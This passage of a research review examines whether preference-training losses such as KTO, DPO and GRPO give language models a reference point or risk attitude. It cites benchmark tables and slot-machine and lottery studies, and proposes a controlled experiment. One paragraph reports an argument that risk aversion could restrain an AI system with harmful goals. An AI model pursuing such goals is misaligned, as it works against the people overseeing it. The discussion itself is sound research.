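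"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" compared human-aware methods with two others on seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, using GPT-4 as the judge. The human-aware methods did at least as well at every size, though the difference was significant only from 13 billion parameters up. Even a simplified PPO with rewards of +1 and −1 matched DPO on every model except the largest.

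Changing KTO's curve also made the method perform worse. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on one dataset and tested on the GSM8K mathematics problems and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Version | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| KTO | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Reference point fixed at zero | 49.5% | 49.0% |
| DPO's curve | 42.5% | 43.2% |
| Straight line | 42.0% | 6.1% |
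| Undesirable examples count double | 47.0% | 30.5% |
| Desirable examples count double | 43.0% | 45.3% |

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that a method that only fits preferences needn't maximize how much people value the responses. Preference data leave the zero of the reward scale arbitrary, but raising every reward by the same amount would change how much someone with a fixed reference point values the responses. They suggest that this may explain why KTO's lead over DPO was larger with human judges than with GPT-4. People preferred KTO's responses to those in the dataset 72.9% of the time, compared with 62.1% for DPO's. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 65.2% and 60.0%.

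### Explanations without psychology

The definition of a human-aware loss is too broad to explain these results. The version of KTO that scored 6.1% uses a straight-line value function that never slopes downwards, so it counts as a human-aware loss, as does the version that scored 52.6%. The definition also doesn't require loss aversion or diminishing sensitivity.

A simpler explanation for the straight line's failure is that an undesirable example keeps pushing down the probability of its response with the same force, however unlikely the response has become. The loss has no minimum, and the policy can drift until it no longer writes sensible text. An S-shaped curve prevents this by flattening out, whether or not it resembles human judgement.

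Statisticians also knew the S-shaped loss before KTO. *A Tunable Loss Function for Binary Classification* (2019) describes it as a smoothed count of errors, with gradients that vanish for most examples. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) proves that it tolerates randomly flipped labels. If the loss on an example is $L$, the loss with the opposite label is $1 - L$. When 20% of the labels are wrong, the average loss is $0.8L + 0.2(1-L) = 0.6L + 0.2$, so minimizing it also minimizes $L$. Much human feedback is noisy, so this tolerance could explain a good part of KTO's success. The tolerance requires equal weights for the two labels, so it holds only without loss aversion.

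KTO weights desirable and undesirable examples equally by default. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that a thumbs-down should produce a stronger gradient than a thumbs-up, but lists a default weight of 1 for both. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving desirable examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones, which is the reverse of loss aversion. They suggest that some tasks, such as preventing toxic output, may need the opposite. The weights also depend on a response's label, not on which side of the reference point it lies, so they would match prospect theory's loss aversion only if training ended with every desirable response above the reference point and every undesirable one below it.

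Ethayarajh and colleagues are fairly cautious. They write that the curve for monetary gambles is "almost certainly different" from the one for how people judge text. They also compare the term "human-aware" to "hardware-aware", which describes software designed around a machine's limits.

In a follow-up, *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) extend the argument to how people misjudge probabilities. They propose that training on a model's own fresh responses works better than training on old ones because fresh responses are closer to what people think the model is likely to write. In their instruction-following tests, fresh responses gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as old ones with DPO, KTO and GRPO. When training on old responses, they closed this gap by clipping probability ratios and regularly replacing the frozen reference model with a recent copy of the policy.

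This result is useful, but most of the gain came from updating the reference model, which could plausibly help for reasons unrelated to human perception. A similar change also helped with mathematics, where a checker supplied the reward. Liu and colleagues assume that people distort the probabilities of text as they do the probabilities of monetary outcomes, which they acknowledge is not guaranteed.

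*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) calls DPO risk-neutral because it considers only the average reward. DPO still counts as human-aware under the earlier definition, which concerns the shape of a curve applied to log-probability ratios rather than uncertain rewards.

### KTO and DPO compared

In the original experiments, KTO and DPO performed about equally well when both followed ordinary fine-tuning on good responses. Without that step, KTO did better on all three Llama models, significantly so on two. It still beat DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama after the researchers discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples and raised the weight of the rest.

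More recent comparisons are mixed. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists KTO behind DPO in all four of its settings on AlpacaEval 2, a test of following instructions. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, KTO's length-adjusted win rate was 33.1% and DPO's was 40.3%. On a second test, KTO was slightly ahead in three of the four settings. These are older models, and the figures for KTO and DPO may predate the paper.

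Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models on one kind of task and tested them on another. After OLMo-3-7B was trained on prompts about cybercrime, 76% of its responses to prompts about violence passed a safety filter with KTO, compared with 58% with DPO. They suggest this may be because KTO labels each response separately. But when they trained Llama-3.1-8B with KTO to summarize Reddit posts, its win rate fell from 79% on those posts to 41% on news articles. Across their tests, the choice of training data mattered more than the choice of loss. These comparisons can't show whether KTO's curve matches human judgement, because methods can win for other reasons.

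### Robots, and a missing measurement

In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) adapted the idea to control tasks such as robot movement. Their method, PRESA, learns from short recordings of behaviour. People or a simulator compare pairs of recordings for performance and mark each recording safe or unsafe. For each recording, PRESA adds up the log-probability ratios of the actions, giving later actions less weight, and subtracts a reference point, which is the average of these sums over the dataset. It then applies KTO's S-shaped loss to the safety labels and uses the result as a constraint while it learns from the comparisons. In their experiments, PRESA learned safe policies with high rewards and outperformed earlier methods.

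As in KTO, the reference point controls how strongly each example counts. The safety label has only two values, so a light scrape and a fatal crash both count as unsafe. A trainer who wanted the policy to avoid fatal crashes more strongly than scrapes would have to add information about severity, for instance by giving recordings of fatal crashes more weight.

*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) extends KTO to language models that generate text by diffusion. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) extends it to pairwise comparisons and applies an explicit risk measure to a response's chances of beating different opponents. This pairwise version therefore does build in an attitude to uncertainty, but the uncertainty is about which opponent the response will meet, not about payoffs such as money.

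Nobody appears to have measured a language model's risk attitude after KTO training. The closest studies used other methods. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) trained models with DPO on choices between lotteries. The model trained on the most risk-seeking choices became the most willing to take financial risks, with limited effect in other areas. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) used DPO to match the risk preferences of individual people. *AI as Decision-Maker* (2024) reports that training models to be helpful, harmless and honest made them more risk-averse. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) found that training based on a written constitution changed answers about risk far more than training on demonstrations.

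These studies varied what the models learned from, so they can't isolate the effect of the loss function. To isolate it, researchers would have to train copies of one model on the same labelled responses, some with KTO's loss and others with DPO's, then offer each copy the same gambles at different levels of wealth.

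## What tests of finished language models show

Researchers have given finished language models many of the choices that psychologists give people, and some models judge options against a comparison level. These tests don't show that a baseline or any other training technique causes this. In one test, the effect appeared in a model that had no training on rewards.

### Slot machines in a prompt

Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-70B to win as much money as possible from eight slot machines. The machines had average payoffs from $15 to $36, in steps of $3. They came in fixed pairs, $15 with $18, $21 with $24, and so on. After each choice, the payoffs of both machines went into a list in the prompt. The model's parameters didn't change, so it could learn only from this list. After 20 rounds, the researchers offered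 every possible pair of machines, including new pairs.

The most informative choices are like the one between the $18 machine, which had usually paid more than its partner, and the $21 machine, which had usually paid less than its partner. GPT-4 Turbo tended to pick the worse machine in such cases, but only when the average payoffs differed by $3. Llama-2-70B chose almost at random.

Both models showed a strong bias when each line of the list also stated how many dollars more or less one machine had paid than the other. With this wording, Llama picked the $33 machine over the $18 one in only 6 of 30 runs. The bias disappeared when the prompt instead asked the models to estimate each machine's payoff before choosing.

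A larger study by the same researchers, *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024), tested four models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 and Mixtral) on five slot-machine tasks. Each model did each task 30 times with each of two prompts, for 1,200 runs in all. One prompt listed the payoffs neutrally, and the other spelled out how they compared. In the final test, 69.8% of the models' choices with the neutral prompt and 82.9% with the comparison prompt were machines that had usually done better than the ones they were paired with in training.

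A machine that has a higher average than its partner often has a high average overall, so these figures need a benchmark. The table compares them with the choices of a player who always picks the machine with the higher average.

| Task | Perfect player | Neutral prompt | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins and losses of up to €1 | 62.5% | 64.3% | 77.6% |
| Wins of one point | 75.0% | 73.8% | 78.7% |
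| Payoffs of about $12 to $39 | 62.5% | 72.1% | 92.6% |
| Payoffs of about $8 to $92 | 96.9% | 81.1% | 93.6% |
| Lopsided payoffs of $10 to $44 | 50.0% | 57.7% | 72.1% |

The perfect player averages 69.4% over the five tasks, almost the same as the models' 69.8% with the neutral prompt. The models showed a significant bias in only two tasks with that prompt, but in four tasks when the comparisons were spelled out. Spelling out the comparisons also raised their accuracy within the original pairs from 74.6% to 81.5%, but lowered it in the final test from 77.1% to 73.4%.

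The last task contains mild versions of the disaster and jackpot options. One machine paid $27 four times in five and $12 otherwise, for an average of $24, while its partner always paid $26. Another paid $27 four times in five and $42 otherwise, for an average of $30, while its partner always paid $28. Hayes and colleagues found that the models, like people, tended to favour the machine that paid more than its partner most of the time, even when its average was lower. GRPO with small groups would teach a policy the same preference, but it is unlikely to explain this result because all four models came out before DeepSeek published the method.

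### Mixing absolute and relative value

To describe the models' choices, Hayes and colleagues fitted a simple learning rule in which the value of a payoff is

$$v = (1-\omega)\,x_{\text{abs}} + \omega\,x_{\text{rel}}$$

The absolute value $x_{\text{abs}}$ is the payoff's position, from 0 to 1, between the lowest and highest payoffs seen so far on any machine. The relative value $x_{\text{rel}}$ is its position between the lowest and highest payoffs in the current round, so with two machines the better payoff gets 1 and the worse one gets 0, however close they are. The weight $\omega$ averaged 0.131 with the neutral prompt and 0.264 with the comparisons.

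A small weight on relative value can reverse a choice. Suppose payoffs have ranged from $12 to $39. A payoff of $18 that was the higher of its pair has an absolute value of 0.22 and a relative value of 1, while a payoff of $21 that was the lower of its pair has values of 0.33 and 0. With $\omega = 0.131$, the combined value is 0.32 for the $18 and 0.29 for the $21. By the same calculation, being the higher of a pair makes up for a gap of about $4 with the neutral prompt's average weight and about $10 with the other prompt's.

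This is a form of reference dependence, because the same $21 is worth more if the partner paid $18 than if it paid $24. The shift test wouldn't detect it, since adding $100 to every payoff on every machine leaves both terms of the formula unchanged. Detecting it requires changing the partner's payoffs while keeping the machine's own payoffs fixed. The experiments did not test whether the models took more risks after losing money, so they provide little evidence about gambling when behind.

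Part of the bias may come from a difference in learning rates. The fitted rule learned about three times as fast from outcomes that supported its earlier expectations as from outcomes that contradicted them. Such a learner tends to repeat its choices, which also favours machines that beat their partners. A version of the rule with these two learning rates but no relative value reproduced some but not all of the bias.

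### The same bias without reward training

Hayes and colleagues also tested gemma-7b, a pretrained model, which was trained only to predict the next token of text. In the task with payoffs of about $12 to $39, 61% of its choices with the neutral prompt and 91% with the comparisons were machines that had beaten their partners, against 62.5% for the perfect player. It therefore showed no bias with the neutral prompt, but with the comparisons its bias was about as strong as that of the four tuned models.

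The prompt also changed the model's internal states. The researchers checked whether the activity of each of the 3,072 units in its last hidden layer tracked the difference in absolute or relative value between the two machines on offer. With the neutral prompt, 19% of the units tracked absolute value and 3% tracked relative value. With the comparisons, the figures were 2% and 72%.

A reward baseline can't have caused this, because pretraining doesn't use rewards. Hayes and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, and it comes from one small model and one task. It still shows that a model can have this bias without reinforcement learning, though reinforcement learning might strengthen or weaken it. A simple explanation is that the list repeatedly puts a winning machine's name next to the word "more", and a model trained to continue text picks up on that pairing.

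Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments on models from 2025 or 2026. The bias may be weaker in these models, because many of them reason before they answer, and estimating payoffs before answering removed it in 2024. However, *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models from four families on 30 test items, and found the reasoning models no less biased. Most deviations ran in the opposite direction from human biases, except for anchoring, in which a number mentioned beforehand pulls a judgement towards it.

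### Risk attitudes before and after tuning

If reinforcement learning gives models a risk attitude, comparing models at different stages of training might reveal it. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* compared six open models: two that were only pretrained, two versions of those same models tuned to follow instructions, and two that the paper calls "RLHF-aligned" (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback).

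The models answered a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance with a neutral prompt and with prompts that encouraged boldness or caution. A higher score means more willingness to take risks. The models also chose between pairs of lotteries, and the researchers tried to predict those choices with many utility functions. The last column gives the accuracy of the best function.

| Model | Neutral | Bold | Cautious | Choices predicted |
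|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.8 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24.9 | 31.4 | 21.5 | 60% |

The instruction-tuned models were slightly more cautious than the pretrained ones, but every model scored as average with the neutral prompt. Tuning had a larger effect on how much a prompt could change the answers. The gap between the bold and cautious scores was 10 points for the pretrained Llama and 27 for the tuned one. The tuned models' lottery choices were also more predictable. For the last model in the table, the best utility function did only a little better than guessing, so it makes little sense to attribute a risk attitude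 to that model.

Prospect theory's value function was one of the candidates but was not the best fit for any of the six models. This is weak evidence against a reference point, because that function is distinctive mainly when lotteries involve losses, and the paper's example lottery offers only gains.

The comparison also can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. One of the two "RLHF-aligned" models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, specializes in mathematics. DeepSeek made the other by fine-tuning Llama on text that R1 generated, so that model was trained by imitation, even though R1 itself was trained with GRPO.

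Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured the risk attitudes of twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Each prompt described two investment portfolios by their expected return $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, both in percent, and the model had to answer with a single letter. The researchers then fitted the utility function

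$$V = \mu - \beta\,(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

where a higher $\beta$ means more aversion to risk. All twelve models were risk-averse, with $\beta$ ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3. Given a choice between a return of 8% with a standard deviation of 15% and a return of 12% with a standard deviation of 35%, the fitted formula predicts that Qwen3-8B would pick the second and Ministral 3 the first.

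The models always preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, but irrelevant details also affected their choices. When both portfolios were identical, most models strongly preferred one of the two letters used to label them. Buchanan and Foster removed this preference from their estimates by swapping the order of the portfolios. Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than one of the original two also changed how strongly the models preferred one of those two over the other.

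These failures show that context affects the models' preferences, but they aren't evidence of a reference point that separates gains from losses, because the study did not compare choices framed as gains with the same choices framed as losses. Researchers who make that comparison in future would also have to swap the order of the options. Otherwise, a preference for the letter A could look like a preference for the safe option.

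### Surveys, lotteries and advice

A clear result on lotteries might not predict what a model does elsewhere. In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) tested 54 models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and 547 people. They gave surveys about risky activities such as skydiving, offered choices between a lottery and a sure payment, and presented real people's dilemmas, such as whether to pay for training in a new career. For the dilemmas, another language model judged which of two pieces of advice was riskier.

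Only 29 of the models answered competently and consistently enough for the main analysis. Among those, each model's survey score predicted how risky its advice was, but its lottery choices did not. Each extra point on the seven-point survey scale was associated with a 5-percentage-point higher chance of recommending the riskier option. The pattern was similar for the advice people preferred to receive, but neither measure predicted the advice they wrote.

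Models often treated the small lotteries, with a prize of $10, as math problems and chose the option with the higher average payoff. Waldner and colleagues assumed that AI agents behave this way. Models differed only when the stakes reached about $1,000. In one example, Grok 4.20 chose a 1% chance of $10 million over a sure $30,000, while Claude Opus 5 chose the sure payment. Yet Claude Opus 5 gave fairly adventurous answers in the survey, rating whitewater rafting 5 out of 7.

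*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion. It measured how cautious a model's decision was for a given belief about the danger, and the models ranked in much the same order of caution in all three tasks. The two findings are compatible if those three tasks resemble each other more than a lottery resembles a request for career advice.

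Fish and colleagues offered only lotteries in which a person could win money or get nothing, so their study, like the others on risk attitude, can't show whether models switch from caution to gambling when the outcomes are losses.

### Other possible causes

A model could pick up a reference point from human writing. The gemma-7b result fits this explanation, but models don't simply copy human choices. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and o1-mini the age, sex, education, income and city of people who had taken part in lottery surveys, and asked the models to answer as those people. The surveys covered about 1,300 people in four cities. Both models chose more cautiously than the real respondents.

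Tuning a model to be helpful and harmless could explain some of the caution. Among the 50 models in the December 2025 version of *AI as Decision-Maker*, a 10% higher ethics score goes with a 2% to 8% lower appetite for risk. If human raters prefer careful advice, caution earns a higher average reward, so almost any method of training on their ratings will make a model more careful.

The reward model can also pass on preferences that the raters never had. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama favoured words associated with agency, while those built on Gemma favoured words associated with communion, or closeness to others. The pretrained models already differed in the same way. So if a model became more cautious during GRPO training, the cause could be its reward model's pretraining rather than how GRPO turns rewards into advantages.

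The prompt is the easiest cause to demonstrate. The model never sees a training baseline, but it can use a score, a target or a comparison in the prompt. In the slot-machine experiments, changing only the wording of past results raised the share of choices for previous winners by 13 percentage points. Information about stakes doesn't always have such an effect. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) tested six models on questions they could decline to answer, with and without telling them the risk. In the high-risk setting, one model's score on medical questions rose only from 0.138 to 0.155.

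A target in the prompt can also make gambling the right choice, as the rule for removing leaders does in Goemans and Fey's model. Researchers who want to detect a reference point must therefore make clear that every dollar is worth the same, whether or not the agent reaches the target.

### Training a risk attitude on purpose

Several teams have trained models to be risk-averse. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that risk aversion could provide some protection if an AI system turned out to have harmful goals, because the system would be more willing to accept a modest, reliable payment for cooperating with people.

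In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained models on low-stakes choices and tested them on choices with much higher stakes. Before training, the main model picked the safer, cooperative option 2.45% of the time. This rose to about 65% with training on worked answers and to 46% with DPO. The best result, about 67%, came from including questions in which several options were equally good.

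*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* used the same test and the same target attitude, constant absolute risk aversion. That attitude corresponds to RS-GRPO's exponential objective with a $\beta$ of −0.01 per dollar, under which an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth the same as a sure $38. Like a policy trained with RS-GRPO, a model that learned this target perfectly would have a risk attitude but no reference point.

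The study trained four models to behave as if a written description of a risk-averse character were always in their prompt. It then tested them on decisions in unfamiliar formats, such as choosing through a software tool. On the two Qwen models, the best character-trained versions made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on example choices. On the two Gemma models, training on examples worked at least as well as character training. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, rejecting gambles that were acceptable under the target attitude. The training also unintentionally strengthened all four models' preference for immediate rewards.

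A trainer can also install a reference point deliberately. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* used DPO to train the six models in the earlier table on choices generated from prospect theory, with a loss-aversion factor of 2.25 and a reference point of 500. On new lotteries, the trained models agreed with the theory's choices 85% to 93% of the time. Applying the formula perfectly would have given 95%, because the choices included random noise. Training other copies with the same DPO loss made them risk-averse or risk-seeking. The labels determined the models' attitude to risk, so a reference point in a finished model is weak evidence of which loss function its trainers used.

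### The missing experiment

To find out whether a training technique causes reference dependence, researchers would need to train copies of one model, changing only how the software turns rewards into advantages, and then test the copies on lotteries framed as gains and as losses. This is the kind of comparison that is also missing for KTO. No published study appears to have run this experiment, although several come close.

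Four studies tested trained language models, but none offered the models a choice between lotteries. Bereket and Leskovec compared GRPO with and without division by the group's spread and measured overconfidence in forecasts. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) made the same comparison with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that removing the division raised a score for how well the model expressed its uncertainty by an average of 0.06. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* measured the quality and variety of answers. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) found that risk-averse reinforcement learning earned higher rewards than ordinary reinforcement learning on the most difficult prompts.

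*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* did offer such choices to models that started out identical but were trained differently. However, the training methods differed in their data as well as their loss functions, and none scored responses relative to a group.

The missing experiment could use lotteries for both training and testing, with the change in points as the reward. One copy of the model would train on rewards with only the group mean subtracted, a second on rewards also divided by the group's spread, a third on ranks, and a fourth on rewards clipped at −1 and 1 before subtracting the mean. A copy without this training would show which preferences the model already had. Rewards of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one wouldn't work, because these adjustments don't change which option is best when there are only two possible rewards.

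The final test could then describe one choice in two ways:

- You have 3 points. Either lose 1 point, or take an even chance of losing 3 points or nothing.
- You have 0 points. Either gain 2 points, or take an even chance of gaining 3 points or nothing.

In both versions, each copy chooses between a final total of 2 points for certain and an even chance of 0 or 3. The copy trained with only the group mean subtracted should learn to take the sure option both times, because that option has the higher average. The copy trained on clipped rewards should gamble in the first version and take the sure option in the second. Dividing by the group's spread or using ranks should make a copy more willing to accept options that risk disaster, but equally so for gains and losses.

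The untrained model may already gamble more with losses than with gains, so the relevant measures are how much training changes the gap between the gain and loss versions, and whether that change differs between the copies. Human writing and earlier tuning can't explain a difference between copies, because all the copies share them.

The copies should also end up equally far from the starting model. Otherwise a method that makes larger updates, as dividing by the spread often does, might appear to change risk attitudes only because it changes everything faster. Chance during training can also leave a lasting preference, so each method needs several runs. If runs of the same method typically differed by 5 percentage points in how often they gambled, five runs per method would reliably reveal only differences between methods of more than about 7 points.

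Researchers could also use larger stakes in the test, to keep the models from treating every choice as arithmetic. They could include requests for advice to see whether any effect spreads beyond lotteries. Finding no difference would be informative only if the copies had learned from their rewards. The simplest check is whether the copy trained with division by the spread takes the disaster option on the training lotteries, as the formula predicts.
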